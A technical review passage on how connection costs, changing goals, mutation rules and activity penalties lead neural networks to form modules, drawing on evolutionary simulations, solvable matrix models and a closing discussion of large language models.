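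The retina task requires no mixing between the two sides until the last step, when the network combines one answer from each. Even if every connection cost the same regardless of length, unnecessary links between the halves would add to the total. A crossing link that does nothing can survive indefinitely under selection for performance alone, but it becomes a disadvantage when connections have a cost. A crossing link that corrects errors is more likely to survive, because performance counts in every comparison. This may be one reason why 44% of the networks that evolved with a cost did not separate left from right.

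### Controls for length, layout and mutation

The researchers ran several controls to check whether something other than the connection cost caused the modularity. In one, they replaced the cost with a random number for each network, in case adding any second objective changed the search. Networks evolved with the real cost were more modular and performed better than networks evolved with the random number. In another control, mutations removed connections up to ten times as often as they added them. The networks kept as many connections as before and did not become modular, presumably because those that lost useful connections left fewer offspring. At least in this task, then, a tendency to lose connections is not enough to produce modularity, and selection has to favour networks with fewer connections.

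Modularity and performance were again higher than under selection for performance alone when the cost was the number of connections rather than their length. The researchers also shuffled the positions of the pixels, so that those from the same half of the retina were no longer neighbours. The median Q was 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the result with the pixels in order.

The effect also appeared in logic tasks, one made up of five independent XORs and another that combined XORs in a hierarchy. Nearly every run with a connection cost produced a separate module for each part, while almost no run without the cost did. Clune and colleagues report that another group, which had read a draft of their study, found the same effect when evolving the layout of computer chips.

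In one control, the networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task with no separate parts that requires information from the whole retina. Networks evolved with a connection cost still had a higher Q than those evolved without one, although their Q was lower than on the standard retina task. A connection cost can therefore raise Q even when there are no subtasks for the modules to match.

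### Sparse networks and the right parts

The likely explanation is sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible connections exist. Like the ring of six nodes described earlier, a ring of sixteen units has no distinct parts, but cutting it into four arcs of four gives

$$Q = \frac{12}{16} - 4 \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

If all sixteen units were connected to one another, the highest possible Q would be 0. Removing connections can therefore raise Q substantially without creating any meaningful modules.

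In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) showed the same relationship in layered networks like those in the evolutionary experiments. They generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, requiring only that every input have a path to the output. These networks had not evolved and performed no task, yet those with fewer connections tended to be more modular. Clune and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own random networks.

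The rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 is therefore weak evidence that the networks evolved to process the two halves of the retina task separately. Normalised Q, which corrects for the number of connections, would be more informative.

The left-right split is better evidence. There are 35 ways to divide eight pixels into two groups of four, so a random even division would separate left from right only about 3% of the time, far below the observed 56%. The layout probably accounts for some of this difference, because a cost on length favours grouping neighbouring pixels whatever the task. But it cannot explain why 39% of the networks contained a perfect detector for each half, since such a network must solve the two subtasks separately. The connection cost thus produced modules that matched the subtasks in a substantial share of runs, and it also made networks sparser.

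Selecting directly for high Q is less successful. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* tried this with the same kind of retina network. The networks had the highest Q of any treatment, but only 22% of them separated the left pixels from the right. Rewarding that particular split raised the share to 92%. Clune and colleagues obtained 56% with a connection cost, though the two studies applied their pressures at different strengths. A connection cost may find the right parts more often because it removes unnecessary links, whereas rewarding Q favors any division that scores well.

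The same study evolved controllers for a simulated six-legged robot. The researchers recommended grouping the outputs by the type of joint movement they controlled. Selection for Q never produced this grouping, while rewarding it directly produced it in 42% of runs. The robots walked about equally well in both treatments, so the recommended grouping may not have been the best. Specifying modules in advance is difficult for many tasks because it isn't obvious what the right parts are.

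### Comparison with changing goals

Clune and colleagues compared the two pressures by running the retina task with goals that switched at different rates. A connection cost with a fixed goal produced as much modularity as the fastest-switching goals and significantly more than slowly switching ones. Combining a cost with changing goals gave a higher modularity score (Q) than either pressure alone.

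The advantage of a connection cost over slowly switching goals makes sense because the cost acts in every generation. The two pressures might also complement each other, because selection for quick adaptation has little effect until some networks are modular enough to adapt faster than others. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost could create this initial modularity, which changing goals could then increase.

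A connection cost is also easier to apply than modularly varying goals. To use varying goals, a designer has to know the subgoals and construct a series of tasks that recombine them, and it is often unclear how to do this for a neural network. A connection cost requires no such knowledge, but it also lacks the information that a series of related goals carries about which parts should be separate. The networks will divide into the right parts only if the way to perform the task with the lowest connection cost happens to divide them that way.

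The comparison measured modularity with Q on a single task, so greater sparsity may explain some of the extra modularity in the combined treatment. The simulation also has limited relevance to biology. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes it as highly abstract, with low structural accuracy because it doesn't represent any real animal, but accurate enough to demonstrate the mechanism.

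### Hierarchy and faster adaptation

Mengistu and colleagues tested whether a connection cost also produces hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. In their main task, four ANDs each took a different pair of the eight inputs, two XORs combined the results of the ANDs, and a final AND gave the answer. They ran 30 populations with a connection cost and 30 without, and measured hierarchy by how unevenly influence was spread across units. A unit has more influence if its signals can reach more of the network.

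Networks evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical and more modular, and they reached a solution in fewer generations. They also computed more of the intermediate ANDs and XORs in identifiable units. Networks evolved without a cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer, though they eventually performed about as well. With or without a cost, evolution reliably produced working networks only when it also rewarded them for behaving differently from the rest of the population, so a connection cost alone is not enough to evolve modular solutions to harder tasks.

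Another treatment selected for high performance, low connection cost and a low modularity score (Q). The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, computed more of the subtasks, and adapted faster to a new goal. Mengistu and colleagues conclude that hierarchy makes adaptation easier independently of modularity.

The same result weakens the case that modularity explains the fast adaptation in the retina experiment, since a connection cost sped up adaptation here even when selection kept Q low. Sparsity could also explain it, because a network with fewer connections has fewer values to adjust after the goal changes. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity might account for some or all of the benefit. The treatment also shows that a network can compute the parts of a task separately without a high Q.

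A connection cost may also help when the method of generating networks makes modules hard to evolve. Later work added a connection cost to HyperNEAT, which had failed to produce modules, and obtained networks that were both regular and modular.

### Learning new skills without forgetting old ones

The networks described so far did not learn during their lifetimes. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tested whether a connection cost reduces catastrophic forgetting, which occurs when a network learns a new task by overwriting the connections it needs for an old one. If different skills used different modules, learning one skill would be less likely to damage another.

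The simulated animal had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. It met four foods in summer and four others in winter. Each season lasted five days, and the seasons alternated for three years. The program chose the poisonous foods at random for each lifetime, so the networks could not evolve with the answers built in. An animal that remembered the summer foods through the winter could eat correctly as soon as summer returned. The networks contained neurons that could turn learning up or down in particular connections, and they received reward and punishment signals depending on whether the animal had eaten well.

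Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 populations with a cost on the number of connections and 100 without. The median performance was 0.94 with a cost and 0.78 without, on a scale where a network that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5. Networks that evolved with a cost learned new foods faster and forgot a smaller percentage of what they had learned.

Another experiment linked this advantage to memory. The researchers erased what each animal had learned at the end of every season, so that no network could benefit from remembering. Networks evolved with and without a connection cost then both scored 0.91. Those evolved without a cost had improved from 0.78, which suggests that old learning had been interfering with new learning. Those evolved with a cost did slightly worse than before, because they could no longer use what they remembered.

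The evidence that modularity was responsible is less clear. The cost also cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5. The reward and punishment inputs formed a separate module from the food inputs in 31% of runs with a cost and 4% of runs without one. Across both treatments, networks with this division scored 0.87 and the others 0.80. This division separates learning signals from skills, so it could improve learning in general without keeping summer and winter knowledge apart. In the other 69% of runs with a cost, the median Q was 0.25, only slightly above the median of 0.20 in runs without one.

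Performance was also more strongly associated with sparsity than with Q. Ellefsen and colleagues favour the view that a connection cost produces modularity, which reduces forgetting, but they acknowledge that sparsity itself could protect old skills. In a sparse network, different skills share fewer connections, whether or not the network divides into modules. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing networks with equal numbers of connections but different degrees of modularity.

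### Evolution without a connection cost

A connection cost would matter less if selection for performance eventually produced sparse, modular networks anyway. Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, looked for this in a population of ten small swimming robots selected over ten generations for gathering light. Average fitness doubled, but modularity and sparsity did not rise, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Within generations, selection did favour robots with fewer connections to the motors, and modularity changed only because it was correlated with sparsity. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment used a single small population and a programming error made the signals inside the controllers oscillate wildly.

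In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) selected networks on prediction error alone, although the results might appear to support the connection-cost hypothesis more strongly. The networks were reservoirs, which have random, fixed connections with loops, and training adjusts only the layer that reads their activity. Dehghani evolved them to predict a chaotic system, and their average connection cost, which combined total connection weight, connection density and path length, fell from about 68 to 29. Dehghani reports that modularity settled in a narrow band around 0.44 and interprets this as a balance between separation and integration.

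But 0.44 is a position on a scale from the lowest Q in the population, $-0.028$, to the highest, $0.036$, and it corresponds to a raw Q of zero. The average raw Q stayed close to zero throughout, so the networks' connection costs fell greatly without the networks becoming modular. The method used to find communities does not search for the highest Q, and may have missed some structure. The genetic algorithm changed only five settings, such as the size of the reservoir and the average number of connections per unit, and the program drew the individual connections at random each time, so evolution could not preserve a useful module. The study shows that networks with lower connection costs need not be modular when selection cannot act on individual connections, but it doesn't refute the connection-cost hypothesis.

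Tosh's *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* is the most thorough test of selection for performance alone. An earlier study by Tosh and a colleague had compared networks with fixed wiring and evolved weights. The modular design performed worse than one of two non-modular designs in networks of 25 units, but better than both in networks of 145 units. This raised the possibility that selection for performance alone would produce the modular design if the networks were large enough.

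Tosh evolved both the connections and the weights of networks with 96 inputs, 48 hidden units and one output, with no penalty for connections. After 10,000 generations, the networks had kept about half of the 4,608 possible connections between the inputs and the hidden units. They were no more modular than networks in which each input had the same number of connections, but to randomly chosen hidden units. This comparison largely removes the effect of sparsity on Q. The evolved networks also performed worse than the networks with fixed wiring, so there was a better design that evolution had not found.

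The result held under many variations. Tosh changed the task, the network size and the mutation rates, and in one version started with no connections between the inputs and the hidden units. In another version, networks could lose connections but never regain them, and they ended up less modular than the random comparison. Tosh concludes that the populations were stuck in local attractors, non-modular states from which small changes did not lead to the better modular design. This agrees with the map from the retina task, where populations selected for performance alone also stayed in non-modular regions that lacked the best solutions.

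To test larger mutations, Tosh trained a small network with eight inputs, then copied the whole network and gave the copy its own inputs. Repeating this produced networks of 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 modules. Performance dropped after each duplication and took longer to recover in larger networks, but it generally rose to a higher level than before. Modules can therefore spread because they perform well, without a changing goal or a connection cost, if a mutation can copy an entire module.

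Tosh's results fit the connection-cost hypothesis, since the runs without a cost in the other studies also failed to produce modules, but they leave open whether a cost would be enough in larger networks. The retina networks had at most 23 units, including the inputs, and in that task solutions with low connection costs were easy to reach from those with high costs. Adding a connection cost to Tosh's simulation would test whether it can also move larger populations out of non-modular states.

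## Mathematical models of when modules form

A simulation can show that modules appeared under certain settings, but it seldom shows which settings were necessary. Several groups have therefore studied networks simple enough to analyse with algebra, usually by reducing the network to one or two matrices. Their results suggest that a connection cost can help or hinder the formation of modules, depending on the cost's mathematical form.

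### An evolving matrix

In the solvable model of Kashtan and colleagues, the evolving network is a matrix $A$ that turns a list of $N$ inputs, $v$, into a list of $N$ outputs, $Av$. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $j$ to output $i$. A goal consists of $k$ input lists and the output list that each should produce. A matrix counts as modular if its nonzero entries form blocks along the diagonal, because each group of outputs then depends only on its own group of inputs.

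The fitness of a matrix is its benefit minus its cost:

$$F(A) = F_0 - \lVert AV - U \rVert^2 - \varepsilon \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The columns of $V$ are the goal's inputs, the columns of $U$ are the desired outputs, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. $F_0$ is the benefit of perfect outputs. The last term penalizes large entries, and $\varepsilon$ is small because correct outputs matter much more than small entries.

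The model changes every entry at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness, rather than mutating a population, but Kashtan and colleagues report similar results with a genetic algorithm. The same equation describes gradient descent with very small steps on a squared error plus a penalty on squared weights. This penalty is a common regulariser, a term in the training loss that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The model therefore applies as directly to a trained linear network as to an evolving one.

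### A two-by-two example

Let $N = 2$, and let goal 1 be to map $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. Each row of $A$ must then add up to 1. Of all pairs of numbers that add up to 1, two halves have the smallest sum of squares, so for small $\varepsilon$ the fittest matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both outputs depend on both inputs. The identity matrix, in which each output copies its own input, also meets the goal, but its squared entries add up to 2 instead of 1. The cost in this model therefore disfavors the modular solution.

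Goal 2 is to map $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -1)$. On its own, it also favours a mixed matrix, with $\tfrac12$ on the diagonal and $-\tfrac12$ elsewhere. But only the identity matrix meets both goals. In the first row, goal 1 requires $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$ and goal 2 requires $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$, so $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{12} = 0$. The same method gives 0 and 1 for the second row.

Switching between the goals leads there quickly. Suppose every entry is $\tfrac12$ when goal 2 begins. The steepest way to improve the first row is to raise $a_{11}$ and lower $a_{12}$ by equal amounts until the row is close to $(1, 0)$. The entries still add up to 1, so the row still meets goal 1. The second row moves to $(0, 1)$ at the same time. When goal 1 returns, almost nothing has to change.

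Under goal 1 alone, an error in a row's sum shrinks at a rate of $4 + 2\varepsilon$, but the matrix moves among the matrices that meet the goal at a rate of only $2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first process takes about 0.25 units of time and the second about 50. Alternating the goals removes the slow direction, because any change that makes no difference to one goal makes a large difference to the other. Kashtan and colleagues prove that this holds for any $N$ if the goals share a modular solution and together contain $N$ independent inputs. The speed-up is proportional to the time needed under a fixed goal, whereas in the circuit simulations it grew as roughly the 0.7th power of that time.

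The model explains the speed-up in the simulations only by analogy. In the simulations, speed meant the time to a first perfect solution. In the model, the matrix soon gives correct outputs even under a fixed goal, and the slow part is the later drift to the lowest-cost matrix. Kashtan and colleagues compare this drift to the plateaus on which circuit populations stall, but they acknowledge that their model lacks the local maxima that make a fixed goal even harder to reach.

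The modular matrix lasts only while the goals keep changing. Under a constant goal, it decays toward the mixed matrix over a time of about $1/\varepsilon$. Modular circuits and networks also lost their modules under a constant goal in the simulations. If the goals switch more slowly than this decay time, the matrix behaves as if the goal were fixed.

### What the goals must share

In the two-by-two case, almost any two goals share a solution, because each goal confines a row of the matrix to a line in the plane, and two lines in a plane nearly always cross. With three inputs and two input-output pairs per goal, each goal again confines a row to a line, but two random lines in three-dimensional space usually do not cross. If the goals are random, the matrix ends up moving around the point where the lines come closest, and it performs poorly on both goals.

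Modularly varying goals avoid this because one block-diagonal matrix meets them all, or nearly does. In one example with three inputs, the squared entries of this matrix add up to 5, compared with 3.7 for the best matrix under one of the goals alone. Some other sets of goals share a non-modular solution, and switching between them leads quickly to it. In this model, alternating goals produce modules only if the solution they share is modular.

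In the circuit simulations, no single network solves both the AND and OR goals, because they need different final wiring. The nearest equivalent in the model is a pair of goals with slightly different modules. The matrix still becomes modular then, and it moves back and forth between two similar modular matrices as the goals switch.

### Counting connections instead of squaring them

The result under goal 1 changes if the cost depends on the number of connections instead of their squared strengths. Each row then needs only one nonzero entry, equal to 1, which can be in either column. Four matrices tie for the lowest cost:

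$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second matrix each output copies the wrong input, and in the last two both outputs copy the same input. All four matrices are sparse and meet goal 1, but only the identity also meets goal 2. A cost on the number of connections removes the mixing but cannot determine which input belongs with which output.

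The tie arises because goal 1 always gives the two inputs the same value, so the data don't cover cases where they differ. The fixed goals in the circuit and retina simulations specified the right answer for every input pattern, but they did not determine the wiring, because many different circuits can compute the same function. A single matrix cannot represent this choice of wiring, because each linear function has exactly one matrix. The model therefore explains how changing goals can single out a modular function, but not why a network would use modular wiring to compute a function that the goal already specifies.

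### Training on both goals at once

If the goals switch very fast, the matrix responds to their average. With half the time spent on each goal, the average fitness is

$$\bar F(A) = \tfrac12 F_1(A) + \tfrac12 F_2(A)$$

In the two-by-two example, the matrix that maximises $\bar F$ is the identity divided by $1 + \varepsilon$. Training on the mixed data from both goals at once would maximise the same $\bar F$, so switching between goals is unnecessary in this case and helps only by supplying more varied data. The result is close to the identity even when time is divided unevenly between the goals, unless one goal takes up nearly all of it.

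Kashtan and colleagues list this as a limitation because the goals in the nonlinear simulations cannot all be met at once. For example, the AND and OR goals for the circuits require different outputs whenever exactly one of the two XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. A network trained on both goals with a squared error would minimize that error by outputting 0.5 for each of those 8 inputs, which is wrong for both goals.

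A network trained on conflicting goals at the same time needs either a signal that indicates the current goal or a separate output for each goal. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, used separate outputs to train one network on five logic rules at once, including AND and OR. When they penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, they could extract a set of weights for each rule that performed that rule better than it performed the others. With a signal or separate outputs, the network never has to be rewired, so ease of rewiring cannot explain why modules form, and something else, such as a penalty, has to favour them.

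Switching can also be worse than joint training. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (2022) compared the two in a network that received a signal indicating the current task. When trials from two tasks were mixed, ordinary gradient descent soon reached 100% training accuracy on both. When the network learned the tasks one after the other, it then treated the first task as if it were the second.

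Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, analysed a case in which switching does produce modules that joint training could not. Their network has several weight matrices $W^p$, each multiplied by a single number $c^p$, called a gate:

$$y = \sum_p c^p\, W^p x$$

Two tasks alternate in blocks. They require different outputs for the same input, and no signal indicates which task is current, so a network trained on shuffled data could only learn their average. Gradient descent adjusts two weight matrices and the gates. In early blocks, it rewrites both matrices after every switch. Later, each matrix specializes in one task, and only the gates have to change after a switch.

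This division of labour appears only if the gates learn fast, if a penalty keeps them positive and their total bounded, and if the blocks are long enough. Without the penalty and the faster learning, the network keeps relearning each task. The effect of speed follows from an exact solution for a switch between tasks that the network has already mastered:

$$\bar w = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tau_c}{\tau_w}\left(1 - \bar c^{\,2}\right)}$$

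Here $\bar w$ measures how far the two weight matrices specialise in different tasks, and equals 1 when they specialise completely. The difference between the two gates, $\bar c$, goes from 1 to $-1$ during the switch. The time constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_w$ are larger for slower learning. Gates that learn faster than the weights protect the weights from being overwritten. Halfway through the switch, when $\bar c = 0$, specialisation falls to 0.71 if gates and weights learn equally fast, but only to 0.97 if the gates learn ten times faster.

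The network is designed with separate weight matrices, so it has modules from the start and only has to assign them to tasks. Sandbrink and colleagues found a similar division in a two-layer, fully connected linear network, but only when the second layer learned faster and had its own regulariser.

### Mutations that multiply

To study the wiring of a function that the goal fully specifies, one needs at least two layers. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, evolved two matrices whose product had to equal a given matrix $G$, with fitness

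$$F = -\lVert AB - G \rVert^2$$

The goal never changed, and connections had no cost. If $G$ is the identity, each output should copy its own input. This goal is modular, but the matrices need not be. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right mixes the two inputs in both middle units, and the one on the left separates them again. Any invertible matrix $A$ works if $B$ is its inverse, so nearly all solutions are mixed.

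Friedlander and colleagues compared two kinds of mutation. Sum-rule mutations, which most simulations of evolution use, add a random number to an entry. Product-rule mutations multiply an entry by a random number, which the researchers consider more realistic. Genetic mutations change the energy of molecular bonds by roughly additive amounts, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

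The difference is easiest to see with only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that have to add up to 1, like a row of the matrix under goal 1. Populations with either kind of mutation soon reach the line $x + y = 1$. Fitness is constant along the line, so only mutation matters there. Sum-rule mutations spread the population out over the line, while product-rule mutations gather it near $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, because multiplying a small number by a random factor usually changes it by only a small amount. Under the product rule, an $x$ close to zero therefore tends to stay there, and an $x$ of exactly zero can never change.

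A second reason is that repeatedly multiplying entries by normally distributed numbers with an average of 1 tends to shrink them. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, but undoing a factor of 0.5 requires a factor of 2, which is rarer. Product-rule mutations still produced sparse solutions when doubling was as likely as halving, so this tendency is not essential.

With two matrices, both mutation rules led to nearly perfect fitness, but only product-rule mutations produced modular matrices when $G$ was modular. These mutations produced matrices with as many zeros as the goal allows. For a typical $D \times D$ goal matrix without zeros, the maximum is $D^2 - D$ zeros in $A$ and $B$ together, or 6 for $D = 3$. Those matrices are sparse but not divided into blocks, since every output depends on every input. If $G$ is diagonal or has separate blocks, the solutions with the most zeros have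 the same blocks. Product-rule mutations thus favour sparse solutions in general, and modules form when the sparsest solution is modular.

The time to a modular solution grew only as about $D^{1.2}$ for matrices of size $D$ from 3 to 10. Selection must not be too strict, because the population has to pass through other solutions before it reaches those with zeros. Sum-rule mutations also led to sparse matrices when no entry could be negative, but Friedlander and colleagues point out that biological interactions generally include both activation and inhibition.

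These results may seem to conflict with the control in the retina experiment, where no modules formed even though mutations removed connections more often than they added them. One possible explanation is that deleting a useful connection lowers performance at once, whereas the other connections have time to compensate when one shrinks gradually. The matrix model is also linear, which makes compensation easier.

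An ordinary gradient step resembles a sum-rule mutation, because it adds a number to each weight whatever the weight's size. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out an exception: gradient descent favours sparse solutions when each weight is itself a product of parameters. If $w = u^2$, for example, and gradient descent adjusts $u$ to reduce a loss $L$, then $w$ changes at the rate

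$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -4w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Each weight $w$ changes at a rate proportional to $w$, so it hardly moves when it is near zero, as with product-rule mutations. Writing weights as products could therefore favour sparsity in training without a penalty, although sparse weights form modules only if the task has a sparse modular solution.

### Variables with a wide joint range

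The models so far consider connections. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, instead asked when the activity of each unit depends on a single variable. Their network receives several variables $s$, encodes them in the activities $z$ of a layer of units, and must recover them perfectly:

$$z = W_{in}\, s + b_{in}, \qquad s = W_{out}\, z + b_{out}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

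Activities cannot be negative, because the units stand for nerve cells, which cannot fire at a negative rate. Among all networks that meet these conditions, the theory describes the one that uses the least energy, defined as

$$\langle \lVert z \rVert^2 \rangle + \lambda \left( \lVert W_{in} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{out} \rVert^2 \right)$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the data.

Suppose a unit responds to two variables, each with a mean of zero: $z = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b$. The constant $b$ must be large enough to keep $z$ from going below zero, but energy use rises with $b^2$. If the weights are positive and $s_1$ and $s_2$ can reach their minimums together, $b$ must be large enough to offset both. Two separate units need constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ that add up to the same amount, but they use less energy because $b_1^2 + b_2^2 < (b_1 + b_2)^2$. If the variables never reach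 their minimums together, the mixed unit can use a smaller constant, and mixing may save energy.

For two variables, every unit in the best network responds to only one variable if and only if the following holds for all nonzero $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\left( \min\,[w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2] \right)^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 \langle s_1 s_2 \rangle > w_1^2 m_1^2 + w_2^2 m_2^2$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the distances of the two variables' lowest values from zero. If a variable extends further below zero than above it, one first reverses its sign. The first term on the left is the squared constant of a mixed unit, the second accounts for correlation, and the right side is the sum of the squared constants of two separate units. The condition does not depend on $\lambda$.

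Suppose each variable is either $-1$ or 1, all four combinations occur, and the two variables agree 99% of the time. If the two ways of agreeing are equally common, and so are the two ways of disagreeing, the correlation is 0.98. The lowest value of $w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$ is $-(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. The left side of the inequality then exceeds the right by at least $0.04\,|w_1 w_2|$, so the units separate the variables.

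Suppose instead that the data consist of the four points $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, equally common. The variables are uncorrelated, but they are never both at an extreme. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the condition fails and the best network contains mixed units.

Geometrically, the condition is that a rubber band stretched around the plotted data points must enclose a certain ellipse. For uncorrelated variables with lowest values of $-1$, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ encloses this circle, but the diamond formed by the four points in the second example does not. If all the corners of the range occur in the data, the variables always separate. Dorrell and colleagues also built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best representation from modular to mixed.

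Their experiments with nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. In one task, an image contained a single bright pixel, and the network reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When activity and weights were penalized and the units could not be negative, different hidden units represented the two variables. The units began to mix the variables as the researchers removed corners of the joint range, but not when they removed the diagonal. Correlations that left the corners in place had less effect than removing corners, even when both made the variables equally dependent.

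The theory may also explain why two studies of grid cells, nerve cells that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, seem to conflict. In one study, rewards were sometimes scattered at random, so every combination of place and reward could occur, and the cells' spatial code remained separate from reward. In the other, the possible reward sites were fixed for the day, and the spatial code became mixed with reward. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a similar task, units for place and reward remained separate until every room had fixed reward sites.

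A few rare data points can decide the outcome partly because the network must achieve perfect recovery. If the network can trade some accuracy for lower energy, very rare points don't affect the outcome. In the example with 99% agreement, the combinations that keep the variables apart might then no longer matter.

### Penalties on weights and on activity

Dorrell and colleagues find that the activity term drives the separation, not the weight term. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, explain why a penalty on squared weights has so little effect. Take a linear network with two layers and replace its middle units with rotated combinations of them. If $R$ is the rotation and $R^T$ its reverse, then

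$$(W_2 R^T)(R W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so the network computes the same function. A rotation also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. For example, a rotation by 45° turns the two-by-two identity matrix into one whose four entries all have size 0.71. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, but every middle unit is now a mixture. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish modular solutions from mixed ones. In the example with goal 1, a squared penalty even favoured mixing, because the goal left the function itself open.

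A penalty with a lower exponent removes the tie. The absolute values of the entries add up to 2.83 for the rotated matrix and 2 for the identity. If a row's entries must add up to 1, the sum of their absolute values is the same for $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, 0)$, but the sum of their square roots is 1.41 for the first and 1 for the second. Shi and colleagues compared exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 in networks that learned five arithmetic rules at once. With exponents of 0.5 and 1, each rule depended on a small set of weights that performed it nearly as well as the whole network. With an exponent of 2, the sets were larger and performed the rules less well.

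The rotation argument is exact only for linear networks. In a nonlinear one, rotating the units of a layer usually changes what the network computes. Qian and colleagues therefore tested nonlinear networks by experiment. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and learned four unrelated functions, each of a different input:

$$y_i = f_i(x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 4$$

The researchers first added random noise to the units during training. Noise of constant size, which is equivalent to a squared-weight penalty in a network with one hidden layer, did not produce modules. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in nerve cells, the connections split into four groups, one for each function. A linear network that had to copy its four inputs stayed densely connected even with activity-dependent noise.

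They then derived a penalty that has a similar effect without noise:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} \left( W_{\ell,ij} \right)^2 \left( h_{\ell,j} \right)^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activity of unit $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$ in the next layer. Each term is the square of the signal that passes along one connection, so a strong connection from an inactive unit adds nothing to the penalty. This penalty produced the four modules, but a squared-weight penalty did not. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive.

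The modules were clear with leaky ReLU units, whose output rises in proportion to positive inputs and which pass on only a tenth of negative ones, but weaker with units whose output levels off for large inputs. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also produced modules, because the disturbance it causes is larger for more active units.

When the researchers used noise to produce modules in small networks, stronger noise made the modules clearer but also increased the error on test data, even after they had switched the noise off. They ran the main experiments at a noise strength of 0.1, which roughly balanced the two effects. The penalty is meant to avoid the slow learning and loss of accuracy that noise causes, but it adds a second objective that can also compete with accuracy.

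The networks also needed enough data. With $D$ separate functions instead of four, the number of training points at which modules appeared grew exponentially with $D$. Qian and colleagues explain this with an estimate. To discover that $y_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, a network has to compare points that lie close enough together to reveal the slope in every direction. That takes about $\beta D$ points in a small region, where $\beta$ is a constant greater than 1. If the range of each input is $L$ and a region has width $\Delta x$, the total is about

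$$N^* \sim \beta D \left( \frac{L}{\Delta x} \right)^D$$

Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions for $D = 4$ and 100 million for $D = 8$. A designer who knew the modules in advance could train each function separately with far less data. The penalty helps a network find modules once it has enough data, but it does not reduce the amount required.

### Whether the assumptions hold in large models

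The clearest results about wiring assume that the task already splits along its inputs. In a language model, most input words matter to many of the variables the model has to compute, so it must compute those variables before it can keep them apart. Qian and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by making two of the four functions depend on rotated combinations of two inputs. With their penalty, the first layer mixed the inputs as needed and the later layers formed four modules. This result is encouraging, but the mixing was linear and involved only two inputs.

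Switching also plays a different role in language models. Training usually shuffles text from many sources, and the text itself often indicates the current task. This resembles joint training with a task signal, so the argument that switching supplies missing information is weaker. Sandbrink and colleagues' model would be relevant if a large model learned conflicting tasks in long blocks without such a signal and some of its parameters could act as fast gates.

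Large models only partly meet the conditions on activity. Many use units whose activity can be slightly negative, and they pass information between layers as numbers of either sign, so Dorrell and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly. The leaky ReLU units in Qian and colleagues' experiment could also have negative activity, which suggests that modules can form without a strict lower limit of zero. But the theorem also requires more units than variables, and a language model may need to represent more variables than a layer has units.

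The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. The mixed solutions to $AB = G$ are just as accurate as the modular ones, so ordinary training does not push a network away from them. A penalty can, but in a large model it competes with a prediction error that never reaches zero. Variables that are useful but rarely occur in certain combinations may then remain mixed.

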